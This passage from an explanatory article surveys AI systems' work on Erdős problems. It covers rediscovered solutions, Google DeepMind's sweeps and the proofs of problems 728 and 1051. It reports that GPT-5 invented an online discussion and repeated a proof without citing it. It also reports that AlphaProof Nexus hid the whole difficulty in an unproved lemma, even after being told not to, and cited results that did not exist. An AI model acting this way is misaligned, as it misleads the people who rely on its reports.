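KoishiChan then noticed that the problem could be solved quickly with a theorem of Rogers. By this theorem, removing the multiples of each number leaves more numbers than removing any other choice of remainders, so only the multiples need checking, and older work had already dealt with them. Tao wrote in a blog post that he could find only three later works that cite Rogers's theorem, and no copy of the result online.

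Accounts of 281 differ partly because of when people wrote them. The Decoder covered it as a newly solved problem, in line with Tao's first verdict. Feng and colleagues, writing at the end of January, called the result redundant in their text but also included it in their table of autonomous AI solutions. Whether 281 was already solved also depends on what counts as a solution. Nobody seems to have published one for 281 itself, and Tao described GPT-5.2 Pro's proof as "rather different" from earlier ones. But on his later account, anybody who knew the older theorems could have answered the question at once, so 281 is a weak example of AI settling something that mathematicians could not.

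Erdős 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on, where the *m*th is the number of ways to choose *m* things out of 2*m*. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many cases in which two products of different coefficients are equal and have no coefficient in common. Aletheia found an infinite family of examples. For every *k* from 3 upwards, the coefficients numbered *k*, 2*k* − 2 and 8*k*² − 8*k* + 2 have the same product as those numbered *k* − 1, 2*k* and 8*k*² − 8*k* + 1. When *k* is 3, 20 × 70 times the 50th coefficient equals 6 × 924 times the 49th. Checking the general formula takes only the ratio between neighbouring coefficients and some cancelling.

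Others later got the same examples from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle. Then somebody found essentially the same question in a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main competition for secondary-school students. A forum commenter had called it "too easy". Bloom had wondered whether Erdős 124 might turn up in a competition, and Erdős 397 did. Feng and colleagues had logs showing that Aletheia found the examples before GPT-5.2 Pro, but they gave up any claim to priority. They concluded that solving an open Erdős problem "can be almost a triviality".

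In problem 1089, Erdős defined *g* as the smallest number of points in *d*-dimensional space that guarantees at least *n* different distances between them. He asked in particular whether *g*/*d*ⁿ⁻¹ tends to a limit as *d* grows. Aletheia showed that for *n* ≥ 2 the limit exists and equals 1/(*n* − 1)!. For *n* = 2, for example, *d* + 1 points can all be the same distance apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane, but *d* + 2 points cannot, so *g* = *d* + 2 and the ratio tends to 1. The full proof combines a simple construction with an upper bound that Eiichi Bannai, Etsuko Bannai and Dennis Stanton published in 1983. The two Bannais had already answered Erdős's question in their 1981 remark.

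### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper while working on Problem 1089, but the 1983 sequel came up many times in its reasoning. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. They checked Aletheia's logs to make sure it hadn't read the old solutions while it worked, but the logs can't show what it had learned in training.

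The clearest example is a question about error-correcting codes that Guruswami and Gopalan put to GPT-5. Bubeck and colleagues describe it in their paper under the heading "a cautionary tale". A graph on *n* points can be written as a string of bits, one for each pair of points, with a 1 if a line joins the pair. A parity check is a fixed list of pairs, and a graph passes if an even number of its lines are on the list. The code consists of all graphs that pass every check. It is "clique-avoiding" if it contains no clique, which is a graph whose lines join every pair in some set of two or more points, with no other lines. Guruswami and Gopalan asked how few checks are enough to exclude every clique.

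About *n* random checks are enough. GPT-5 first gave several faulty arguments that essentially no smaller number would work, and it made up an online discussion in which one of the two researchers had asked this question and received the answer *n*. When the researchers challenged it, it produced a correct proof that at least *n*/2 (rounded down) checks are necessary.

The proof turns sets of points into solutions of equations. Each point gets a variable, equal to 1 if the point is in the set and 0 otherwise. Whether the set's clique passes a check depends on whether a sum of products of two variables is even, so *r* checks become *r* quadratic equations modulo 2. One more equation, which is linear, requires the set to have an even number of points. By the Chevalley–Warning theorem, the number of solutions is even if the degrees of the equations add up to less than the number of variables.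 Here the degrees add up to 2*r* + 1. The empty set is always a solution, so if 2*r* + 1 is less than *n*, there is also a set of at least two points whose clique passes every check.

Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without GPT-5, a way to exclude every clique with exactly that many checks. They thought they had fully answered a question that had intrigued them for years. Then they learned that a paper by Noga Alon contained GPT-5's proof and a different construction for the half they had found themselves.

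An identical proof doesn't conclusively show copying, since Chevalley–Warning is a natural tool for equations like these. But GPT-5 Pro could name the paper when asked in a different way, and Guruswami and Gopalan believe that GPT-5 repeated Alon's argument without citing its source. The solution to Erdős 281 is much less suspicious, because the proof was different and Rogers's theorem wasn't online for a model to learn.

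In judging what AI can do, it matters a lot whether a model worked out a proof afresh or remembered it. A fresh proof is evidence of ability even if it turns out to be old, but a remembered one shows little more than the October literature search did, and is less useful without the reference.

### Why AI rediscovered so much

Human mathematicians seldom announce a result and then find it already in print. Feng and colleagues say this happened more often with the AI solutions mainly because those solutions were simple. Easy answers tend to appear as a remark in a paper about something else or as an exam question, and no index links them to Erdős's problems.

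If an easy question has been in print since 1980, there is a fair chance that somebody has answered it. Bloom stops listing a problem as open when he hears of a solution, so the easy problems still on the open list are either ones that people never looked at or ones whose solutions are hard to find. AI systems were best at the easy problems, so this selection meant they kept running into lost solutions.

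AI users also tend to search the literature later than specialists do. A specialist usually reads about a problem before solving it, and has colleagues who might recognise the answer. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the models' solutions. He and others in his position got the proof first and looked for older work afterwards, if at all. Even Google's team, which had experts to consult, found that the slowest part of the project was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended question.

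The contrast with human work is probably smaller than it looks. The people who set the Chinese test answered an Erdős problem, and so did the Bannais, apparently without knowing it. Marshall Hall gave a counterexample to Erdős 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. Erdős missed a consequence of his own theorem. None of them announced that they had solved an open problem, so they had nothing to retract. AI companies and hobbyists made such announcements, and dozens of people on Bloom's site were ready to check them.

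In January 2026 Tao reported that AI had solved Erdős 728 more or less autonomously and that, as far as anyone knew, the result was not in the literature. He added that in most of the earlier cases, somebody had later found an existing solution in the literature.

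## Erdős 728 and the first new but minor solutions

Before AI solved Erdős 728 in January 2026, it had helped produce a few new results on Erdős problems. Two papers from November 2025 describe some of them. The results were modest, and people did much of the work.

### AlphaEvolve's small improvements

In 1955 Erdős posed the minimum overlap problem. The goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets, *A* and *B*, of *n* numbers each, so that the most common difference *a* − *b*, with *a* in *A* and *b* in *B*, occurs as few times as possible. For large *n*, this minimum is about a fixed fraction of *n*. Nobody has determined the fraction exactly, but it is a little over 0.379. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, lowered the upper bound on it from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

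AlphaEvolve looks for mathematical objects that score well on a numerical test. A person writes the scoring program. A language model then writes many search programs, and each gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. The most successful programs become the starting point for the next round.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best published results on most of them and improved on several. They think experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, but AlphaEvolve usually needed no more than a few hours of preparation per problem. On one of the easier problems, it beat the published bound with only a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model. On Erdős problem 848, it found nothing better than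 Erdős's own example, though this doesn't prove that nothing better exists.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reports a new record for the overlap problem, a bound of 0.380876. The improvement is 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Even the paper's baseline, which kept the best of 25,600 attempts, beat AlphaEvolve.

A tiny numerical gain can still be useful to mathematicians. AlphaEvolve made one gain in the eighth decimal place on the arithmetic Kakeya problem, which compares the sums and differences of pairs of numbers. Its constructions for that problem inspired Tao to write a separate paper.

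### GPT-5's idea for Erdős 848

In Problem 848, posed in 1992, Erdős asked for the largest set of whole numbers up to *N* such that *ab* + 1 is never squarefree, meaning it is always divisible by a square larger than 1, for any members *a* and *b* of the set, even when they are equal. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is a multiple of 25. They make up 4% of all whole numbers. The problem was to prove that no larger set works once *N* is large.

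Wouter van Doorn had posted the first step on Bloom's site. He took *a* = *b* and observed that the square of some prime must divide *a*² + 1, which limits the set to about 10.5% of all numbers. Sawhney turned a further comment by Stijn Cambie into a prompt for GPT-5 Pro, which produced the main idea of the eventual proof after 21 minutes.

Suppose the set contains a number *b* whose remainder is neither 7 nor 18 (18 works as well as 7). For any member *a* with remainder 7 or 18, *ab* + 1 is then not a multiple of 25, so the square of some other prime must divide it, which happens much less often. The limit drops to about 5.5%. If *b* is even, it drops to 3.8%, which is less than Erdős's example achieves, so a set as large as his can't contain an even number of this kind.

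GPT-5 tried to finish the argument but made many errors. Sawhney completed it by working through the remaining cases. Bubeck and colleagues describe GPT-5's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics".

### What Erdős 728 asks

Erdős 728 is about factorials, the products *n*! = 1 × 2 × … × *n*. If *a* + *b* = *n*, then *a*! *b*! always divides *n*!. If *a* + *b* is larger than *n*, it may not. Erdős had shown in the 1960s that when *a*! *b*! does divide *n*!, the excess *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* is at most a constant times log *n*. In 1975 he, Graham, Ruzsa and Straus considered a weaker condition, with an extra factor on the right:

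*a*! *b*! divides *n*! *k*!, where *k* = *a* + *b* − *n*.

For example, 7! × 5! divides 10! × 2!, and the quotient is 12. But 6! × 4! does not divide 8! × 2!, although the excess is again 2.

The listed problem asked for solutions with *k* larger than a constant times log *n*, and with *a* and *b* at least some fixed fraction of *n*. This is too easy, because when *a* = *b* = *n*, the excess is also *n* and the two sides are equal. Prime Reboot's *Open-access mathematical research insights*, which reproduces Bloom's entry, also mentions solutions with very large *a* and *b* noticed by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof team. According to the entry, the four authors no doubt intended a condition such as *a*, *b* ≤ (1 − ε)*n* for some small ε > 0, which excludes these cases.

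In the version that people on the site settled on, *k* also has to lie in a narrow range:

*C*₁ log *n* < *k* < *C*₂ log *n*,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ can be any positive constants with *C*₁ < *C*₂. The page for Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* gives a formal statement with this range, and notes that the website was still showing a trivial version.

### How Barreto got the proof

Barreto and Price started with a free version of ChatGPT and randomly chosen problems, until an AI researcher gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) names only Barreto as the person who ran the AI systems for that problem.

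On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a first proof, which GPT-5.2 Pro had written informally and Aristotle had turned into Lean. The proof settled one reading of the vague question, but commenters on the site agreed that it was only a partial result and worked out which version Erdős had probably meant. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version and got a positive answer. By 6 January Aristotle had produced a Lean proof.

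Some people thought at first that the second proof depended on a human's mathematical observation, but Barreto explained that he had not given the model one, and Tao vouched for this. People had still supplied a precise question, which was a real part of the work on this problem, and feedback that the first answer wasn't enough.

KoishiChan, who had found the earlier solution to Erdős 333, then searched for an older solution to 728 and found none. Erdős had misformulated the problem, and people had reconstructed a sensible version only in the previous few months. Tao thought this probably explained why the search found nothing, since there had been little chance for anyone to publish a solution.

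### The idea of the proof

The proof looks for solutions of one special form, with *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*. Write C(*x*, *y*) for the number of ways to choose *y* things out of *x*. After some cancelling, the condition becomes

C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*).

This holds exactly when, for each prime *p*, the number on the right has at least as many factors of *p* as the number on the left.

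Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that the number of factors of *p* in C(2*m*, *m*) equals the number of carries when one adds *m* to itself in base *p*. The example with 7, 5 and 10 has *m* = 5 and *k* = 2. In base 3, *m* is written 12, and doubling it produces two carries, so C(10, 5) = 252 contains two factors of 3.

For the left side, the proof uses the fact that C(*m* + *k*, *k*) never contains more factors of *p* than whichever of the numbers *m* + 1, …, *m* + *k* contains the most. In the example those numbers are 6 and 7, and 6 contains a single factor of 3, so two carries are more than enough.

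A prime *p* above 2*k* causes no trouble, because if a high power of *p* divides *m* + *i*, where *i* is at most *k*, then *m* ends in a run of large digits in base *p*, and large digits produce carries when *m* is doubled. In base 10, for example, if *m* + 3 ends in 000, then *m* ends in 997, and doubling those three digits produces three carries.

For smaller primes, the proof picks *m* at random between a large number *M* and 2*M*. On average, at least about a third of the digits examined are large enough to force a carry, which gives at least on the order of log *M* / log log *M* carries. The numbers just after *m* rarely contain nearly that many factors of *p*. Since *k* is about the size of log *M*, there are few of these primes, and their chances of spoiling *m* add up to less than 1. Some *m* must therefore work for all of them. Repeating the argument with ever larger *M* gives infinitely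 many solutions.

### Pomerance's earlier method

Carl Pomerance had combined the same two ideas, Kummer's theorem and digits that behave as if random, in a 2015 article on the divisors of C(2*m*, *m*). He proved that for any fixed *k* ≥ 1, the number *m* + *k* divides C(2*m*, *m*) for almost all *m*. Sothanaphan identifies two differences in the AI proof, where *k* grows with *m* and the divisor is C(*m* + *k*, *k*) instead of *m* + *k*.

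When commenters asked Pomerance about the proof, he replied on 11 January that he should be able to get a similar result by modifying his own argument and adding a lemma, which turned out to be identical to one in the AI proof. He then wrote a note showing that C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*) for almost all *m* even when *k* is as large as *e* to the power 0.8√(log *m*), which eventually exceeds every multiple of log *m*. Tao had observed that the AI's argument could also be extended to a similar range, so its method could prove a stronger result than the model had obtained.

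Part of the answer dates from 1968. Erdős had set a related problem in a Swiss journal, and the solutions published that year show that the product (*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)…(*m* + *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*) for almost all *m*, provided *k* is a small enough multiple of log *m*. C(*m* + *k*, *k*) is that product divided by *k*!, so it also divides C(2*m*, *m*). This settles problem 728 when the constants *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small, and the AI proof covers constants of any size.

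AI systems then solved Erdős 729 on 10 January and Erdős 401 on 11 January, again autonomously. People later noticed that modified versions of the argument for 728 settle both. Sothanaphan derives all three answers from a single theorem. They count as three solved Erdős problems, but mathematically they are much closer to one result.

### How much it mattered

Tao called 728 a milestone and a sign of a "genuine increase in capability" in recent months. He also grouped it with other cases in which AI had used existing methods, and noted that people had located similar results with similar proofs. He was more interested in how quickly people could now write and rewrite explanations of the solution than in the solution itself. Boris Alexeev had used Aristotle to simplify its own Lean proof, and Sothanaphan had worked with ChatGPT to turn the simplified proof into ordinary mathematical prose.

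The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reported the milestone and Tao's warning against reading too much into it. Ten months later, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counted 728 among the "low-hanging fruit", as an open but minor problem solved with known methods.

AI companies had reasons to emphasise what the results implied about AI. The abstract of OpenAI's November paper describes its contributions, which include four new results in mathematics, as "modest in scope but profound in implication", given how fast AI was progressing. Both parts of that description were reasonable, since the results were small but AI went on to settle famous conjectures within a year. The results were therefore important as early evidence of AI's progress, but this didn't make Erdős 848 or 728 more important within mathematics.

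Later in January, Tao described a trade-off between how much of a solution AI had produced and how difficult or novel the solution was. The fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique, as with 728. In other cases AI improved an existing solution, for example by completing a partial result. Moderately complicated and novel solutions came from long exchanges in which AI supplied key steps or calculations. The difficult research papers were mostly traditional human work, with AI helping on secondary tasks such as code, references and pictures.

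### Tao's record of AI contributions

Tao listed these cases separately on a public wiki page about AI and Erdős problems. The page's latest data are from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, counted the problems in each category.

| Category | What it covers | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | No significant human involvement; no comparable literature found | 57 |
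| AI alongside literature | No significant human involvement; comparable literature found afterwards | 24 |
| AI building on literature | No significant human involvement; comparable literature known beforehand | 37 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant human involvement | 116 |
| Literature search | AI searches for earlier or related work | 77 |
| Formalisation | Formal versions of listed proofs or results | 184 |
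| Rewriting | Help with wording or explanation | 9 |
| Computation | Help with calculations | 3 |

Collaborations cover about twice as many problems as standalone work, and literature search also covers more than standalone work does. The 57 standalone problems are the closest to what people usually mean by "AI solved an open problem", but Jiang and colleagues warn that the record mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, so 57 is not a count of confirmed solutions. The categories also overlap, so adding them up counts some problems more than once.

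An entry can change category when somebody finds an older paper, as had happened with most of the AI results by January. By the end of June, the "alongside literature" category was less than half the size of the standalone one. AI may have begun to produce new solutions, or people may not yet have found the older papers for the latest results.

Tao also cautioned that the difficulty of Erdős problems varies by orders of magnitude, whereas the totals give every entry equal weight.

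The record also doesn't list every problem that people tried, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Tao warned that failures rarely get published while successes go viral. A separate database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven did track attempts, and it showed success rates of only one to two percent, according to The Decoder's January article *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

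## Google DeepMind's sweeps of the whole list

Google DeepMind twice ran an AI system on hundreds of Erdős problems and published the number attempted as well as the number solved. In December 2025 it used Aletheia, which writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. In a second study, published in May 2026, it used AlphaProof Nexus, which writes proofs in Lean.

Most announcements about Erdős problems lacked this denominator. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that they ran the first study for this reason. The two studies are the best evidence of how significant it was at the time to solve a problem on the list, because they show whether the systems were solving hard problems or just a few easy ones among hundreds.

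### From 700 problems to four new answers

Aletheia has three parts, all built on Google's Gemini model. The first writes a solution, the second checks it for flaws, and the third revises it. This repeats until the solution passes the check or Aletheia reaches its limit on attempts. The team separated checking from writing because the model often detected mistakes in a finished answer that it had missed while writing it. Aletheia can also search the web.

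From 2 to 9 December, the team ran it on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open, which produced 212 potentially correct answers. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, quickly narrowed these to 27, which a smaller group of experts studied closely. Twelve of the 212 never got a clear verdict, for example because the question was open-ended. The table uses the counts in the final version of the study by Feng and colleagues, and percentages calculated from them.

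| Stage | Problems | Share of previous stage | Share of all 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked open and attempted | 700 | – | 100% |
| Potentially correct, according to Aletheia | 212 | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Clearly marked right or wrong by people | 200 | 94.3% | 28.6% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Answered the intended question | 13 | 20.6% | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 30.8% | 0.6% |
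| New and complete | 2 | 50.0% | 0.3% |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed, even though Aletheia's own checker had accepted them. People had to read more than ten of these for every useful answer. Feng and colleagues remark that people who say AI is "accelerating science" usually count the cases where it saved time and leave out the hours spent on checking.

The study's best-known figure is 6.5%, which *LeanMarathon*, a 2026 paper on translating proofs into Lean, also cites. It is the 13 answers to intended questions divided by the 200 graded answers. This is much too high as a success rate for solving open problems, because it leaves out the other 500 attempts and includes nine problems whose answers were already in print. Aletheia found five of those answers in the literature, including the one for Erdős 333, and rediscovered the other four, including those for 397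 and 1089. It produced something new for one problem in 175 and a complete new solution for one in 350.

The four answers classified as new may not all be new, and Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. At one point they counted nine. The number fell as they and outside experts found older papers or noticed that a question was not the intended one. None of the nine was removed because of a mathematical error.

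The team was partly responsible for the 50 correct answers to the wrong question. It hadn't given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's site uses, so Aletheia often used another legitimate meaning of a technical term. ("Convolution", for example, has two standard meanings in number theory.) But Aletheia also tended to answer the easiest reading of a problem, even when an expert would have seen at once that it wasn't the intended one. Better instructions would have reduced the 50 but not necessarily increased the 13, because answering an easy misreading doesn't show that Aletheia could have answered the real question.

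The rates also describe only one system in one week. Within about a month, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved problems 205, 401, 728 and 729, which Aletheia had not. When the team gave the 13 problems on which Aletheia had succeeded to Gemini Deep Think, a simpler system using the same underlying model, it solved eight with about twice the computing power. Aletheia had found the answers to four of the other five in published papers, so much of its advantage came from searching the literature.

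### Three small results and Erdős 1051

The two complete solutions were to Erdős 652 and Erdős 1051. For Erdős 654 and Erdős 1040, Aletheia answered only part of the problem.

Problem 654 concerns *n* points in the plane, no four of them on a circle. The question is whether one of them must have nearly *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on each of two perpendicular lines, in pairs that mirror each other across the crossing point. From any point on one line, the two members of a pair on the other line are equally far away, so no point has more than about ¾*n* different distances. The points' distances from the crossing point are powers of 2 on one line and powers of 3 on the other, which ensures that no circle passes through four of them.

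Feng and colleagues write that such a simple counterexample "makes one wonder how carefully the problem was thought through". Erdős had called the idea "perhaps too optimistic". In other papers he added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which rules out Aletheia's example. Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong.

Problem 652 also concerns distances. In a set of *n* points, some can have unusually few different distances to the rest, as the centre of a circle does to the points on it. Suppose we rank the points by how many different distances they have, lowest first, and write the smallest possible count for the *k*th point as roughly αₖ√*n*. Erdős asked whether αₖ grows without limit as *k* increases.

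αₖ does grow without bound. Aletheia drew circles centered on each of the first *k* points and passing through all the others. Every other point then lies on *k* circles, and a 1998 theorem of Pach and Sharir limits how often points can lie on circles. This forces αₖ to be at least a constant times *k*^(1/4). Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the theorem, which Aletheia quoted with the wrong exponents.

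Problem 1051, which Erdős and Graham posed in 1980, produced the strongest result. It concerns increasing sequences of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … that grow extremely fast, such as 2, 4, 16, 256, where each term is the square of the one before. More exactly, the 2ⁿ-th root of aₙ must eventually stay above some fixed number greater than 1. The question is whether the sum

1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

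is always irrational. Growth this fast is not enough for a plain sum of reciprocals. The sequence 2, 3, 7, 43, …, in which each term is one more than the product of all earlier terms, grows at this rate, yet ½ + ⅓ + 1/7 + 1/43 + … equals exactly 1.

Aletheia proved by contradiction that the answer is yes. Suppose the sum is a fraction *p*/*q*. Let Pₙ be the product of the first *n* terms of the sequence, and let Rₙ be the part of the sum from 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) onwards. Multiplying by *q*Pₙ clears the denominators of *p*/*q* and of everything before Rₙ, so *q*PₙRₙ must be a positive whole number.

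Comparing these whole numbers for successive values of *n* shows that aₙ₊₁ is never more than a fixed multiple of Pₙ. It follows that aₙ is roughly L^(2ⁿ) for some L greater than 1. Then Pₙ is roughly L^(2 × 2ⁿ), while Rₙ is close to its first term and so roughly 1/L^(3 × 2ⁿ). Their product shrinks towards zero, and so does *q*PₙRₙ, which is impossible because *q*PₙRₙ is a positive whole number and so at least 1.

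Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original proof. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought one important step was too loose because the proof justified it only by appeal to "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper uses a proof from another run. Kevin Barreto later formalized the solution in Lean.

### Why none of them merited a paper

The team's experts judged that none of the four new answers merited a research paper by itself. Feng and colleagues proposed a scale for AI results that runs from "negligible novelty" to "landmark breakthrough". The experts graded 1051 as "minor novelty", the second-lowest grade, and the other three as "negligible novelty". Most of the graders worked for or with Google DeepMind, so they had reason to be generous, which makes the low grades more believable.

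They thought slightly more highly of Problem 1051, tentatively calling it a "slightly non-trivial" problem of "somewhat broader (mild) mathematical interest". Other mathematicians had published on closely related questions, and the proof did not seem to copy any earlier argument. Human mathematicians, Aletheia and Deep Think then generalised the result together, and this work became a research paper.

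Aletheia's best independent work at the time was all the mathematics for a paper on certain constants in arithmetic geometry, a topic unrelated to the Erdős problems. The team considered the paper good enough to publish. The question came out of recent research by Tony Feng, one of the project's leaders, and two colleagues. They had calculated some examples but did not know how to find the constants in general, so at least three people already wanted the answer.

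Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The most direct evidence is that nine of the answers were already in print. The new answers are less direct evidence, since a short proof can still be hard to find, but the counterexample to Problem 654 is so elementary that probably few people had looked for one. The explanation fits Problem 1051 least well, and the team were not sure that even the right expert would have found it easy.

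This conclusion doesn't apply to the 687 problems that Aletheia left unsettled, some of which leading mathematicians had worked on for decades. A system that succeeds on 2% of a list of problems that vary widely in difficulty will mostly succeed on the easiest ones, so the solved problems are a poor guide to how hard the rest are.

### AlphaProof Nexus and the nine statements

The second study, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), used Lean to avoid most of the checking that had taken up so much of the first. Its system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a theorem in Lean with a placeholder for the proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a proof, Lean reports the errors and the model tries again. It can pass gaps to AlphaProof, an older Google DeepMind system built for olympiad problems. A cheaper model ranks the unfinished proofs,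 and later attempts build on the better ones.

The team tried all 353 formal statements about Erdős problems that were then in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's open collection, and solved nine, or 2.5%. On many of the others, AlphaProof Nexus left the entire difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and kept doing so when told not to. It also relied on "established results" that did not exist. Lean doesn't accept a proof with gaps, but a busy reader might have missed either problem in a prose proof.

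The Decoder's headline for the results, *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, is true, but a formal statement may be only part of a problem or a variant of it. In a footnote to their paper, Adamczewski and Bloom trace the nine statements to seven problems and count four of those as unambiguously resolved.

| Problem | Statements solved | What became of the problem |
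|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1 | Resolved, by disproving a weaker claim of Tenenbaum's |
| 125 | 1 | Resolved |
| 152 | 1 | Resolved |
| 846 | 1 | Resolved |
| 741 | 2 | Marked solved, but one part depends on the meaning of "density" |
| 12 | 2 | Still open, with two of three parts settled |
| 138 | 1 | Still open, with only a variant settled |

The 353 statements also include separate parts and variants of the same problem, so the denominator needs the same correction. Reporting nine out of 353 makes it look as if nine problems were solved. Changing only the numerator, to four out of 353, would understate the success rate per problem.

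Problem 125, one of the four clear successes, comes from the 1996 paper that contains the harder version of Erdős 124. Let *A* be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and *B* the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem was to determine whether the sums of a member of *A* and a member of *B* have positive lower density. They don't, and the proof uses places where a power of 3 nearly equals a power of 4, such as 243 and 256. The largest member of *A* below 243 is 121, and the largest member of *B* below 256 is 85, so no sum falls between 207 and 242. Similar gaps appear at larger near-coincidences, and the proof combines them to show that the sums' share of the numbers up to *N* gets arbitrarily close to zero for suitable *N*.

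Problem 741 is less clear because the answer depends on the definition of density. Suppose the sums of two members of a set *A* have positive density. Can *A* always be split into two sets whose own sums both have positive density? AlphaProof Nexus showed that the answer is no for exact density and yes for upper density. The question is still open for lower density.

Nobody can ask Erdős which version of a problem he meant, but the team could ask Ben Green about problem 57 on his own list. AlphaProof Nexus had solved a version about real-valued functions, and Green told the team that he had intended complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and AlphaProof Nexus proved that it worked.

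### What a few hundred dollars bought

Tsoukalas and colleagues give the cost as a few hundred dollars per problem, but they acknowledge that this isn't the full cost of discovery, because they had to try all 353 statements to find the nine their system could solve. If each attempt cost $300, the whole sweep would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement solved. The real figure may well be higher, since a failed attempt could run to 3,000 rounds before the team stopped it.

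Afterwards they tested a much simpler system, in which Gemini wrote proofs and corrected them using Lean's error messages. It also solved all nine, though the full system was two to five times cheaper on the two hardest. Smaller Gemini models solved none, and neither did AlphaProof alone, so the successes depended mainly on a strong general-purpose model. The comparison favoured the full system because it left out the 344 statements that the full system had failed on, some of which the simpler one might have solved.

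AlphaProof Nexus had a higher success rate on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work that also records unproved observations about its sequences. It proved 44 of 492, or 9%. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the mathematical significance of these conjectures as uncertain, so solving one is weaker evidence that anyone needed the answer than solving an Erdős problem is.

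### Bloom's site as a benchmark

By early 2026, AI companies had begun to treat the site as a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that this became possible once Bloom had put the problems in one place. Most of the problems are in areas where language models do relatively well. They range from very easy to very hard, so even a weak system can solve a few.

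People now discussed the "per-problem cost" of running the model instead of Erdős's prizes. Researchers also reused the solved problems. *h1* (2026) compares a newer system with AlphaProof Nexus on six of the nine problems Nexus had solved. But anyone can download the proofs of those six, and Feng and colleagues point out that a research problem is effectively "single use" as a test of AI systems that can search the internet.

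Bloom objected to treating his list as a meaningful benchmark for AI progress. He argued that the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people had already put into them. Many of the ones AI solved had been forgotten until his website made them popular, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

Google DeepMind's own results support him. A count of solved problems gives Problem 652, which follows almost immediately from a known theorem, the same weight as Problem 1051. The 353 statements were the ones that contributors had happened to write in Lean, and nobody had selected them for their interest. Jiang and colleagues add that scoring well on a benchmark is a different kind of achievement from settling an open research question, and not a step towards it.

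His objection is weaker against the sweeps than against a bare count of successes. Trying every problem on a mixed list and reporting the failures gives a fair estimate of how often a system can solve the easy ones. But someone still has to judge the problems to tell whether any of the answers mattered. Bloom estimates that before he picked out his 68 problems in August 2026, AI had solved only three to five of that calibre.

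## Erdős 1196 and the unit distance conjecture: solutions that mattered

In spring 2026, AI solved two problems on Bloom's list that specialists already cared about. In April, Liam Price got a proof of Erdős 1196 from GPT-5.4 Pro. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is Erdős 90 and one of Erdős's best-known questions. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had thought little of AI's earlier solutions to Erdős problems, found both results interesting.

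### Sets in which no number divides another

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 101 to 200. Mathematicians began to study such sets in the 1930s, after Erdős used one to simplify a proof about abundant numbers, which are smaller than the sum of their proper divisors.

One way to measure a primitive set *A* is to add up 1/(*a* log *a*) over its members *a*. Erdős proved in 1935 that this sum, *f*(*A*), never exceeds a certain constant. He later conjectured that the primes have the largest sum, about 1.637. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved this in a paper published in 2023.

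In Problem 1196, posed in 1966, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of *A* is at least *x*, then *f*(*A*) is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. The 1 can't be lowered, because *f* of the set of numbers with exactly *k* prime factors approaches 1 as *k* increases. Lichtman had proved the statement with 1.399 in place of 1. GPT-5.4 Pro proved it with 1 and showed that the extra amount is at most a constant divided by log *x*.

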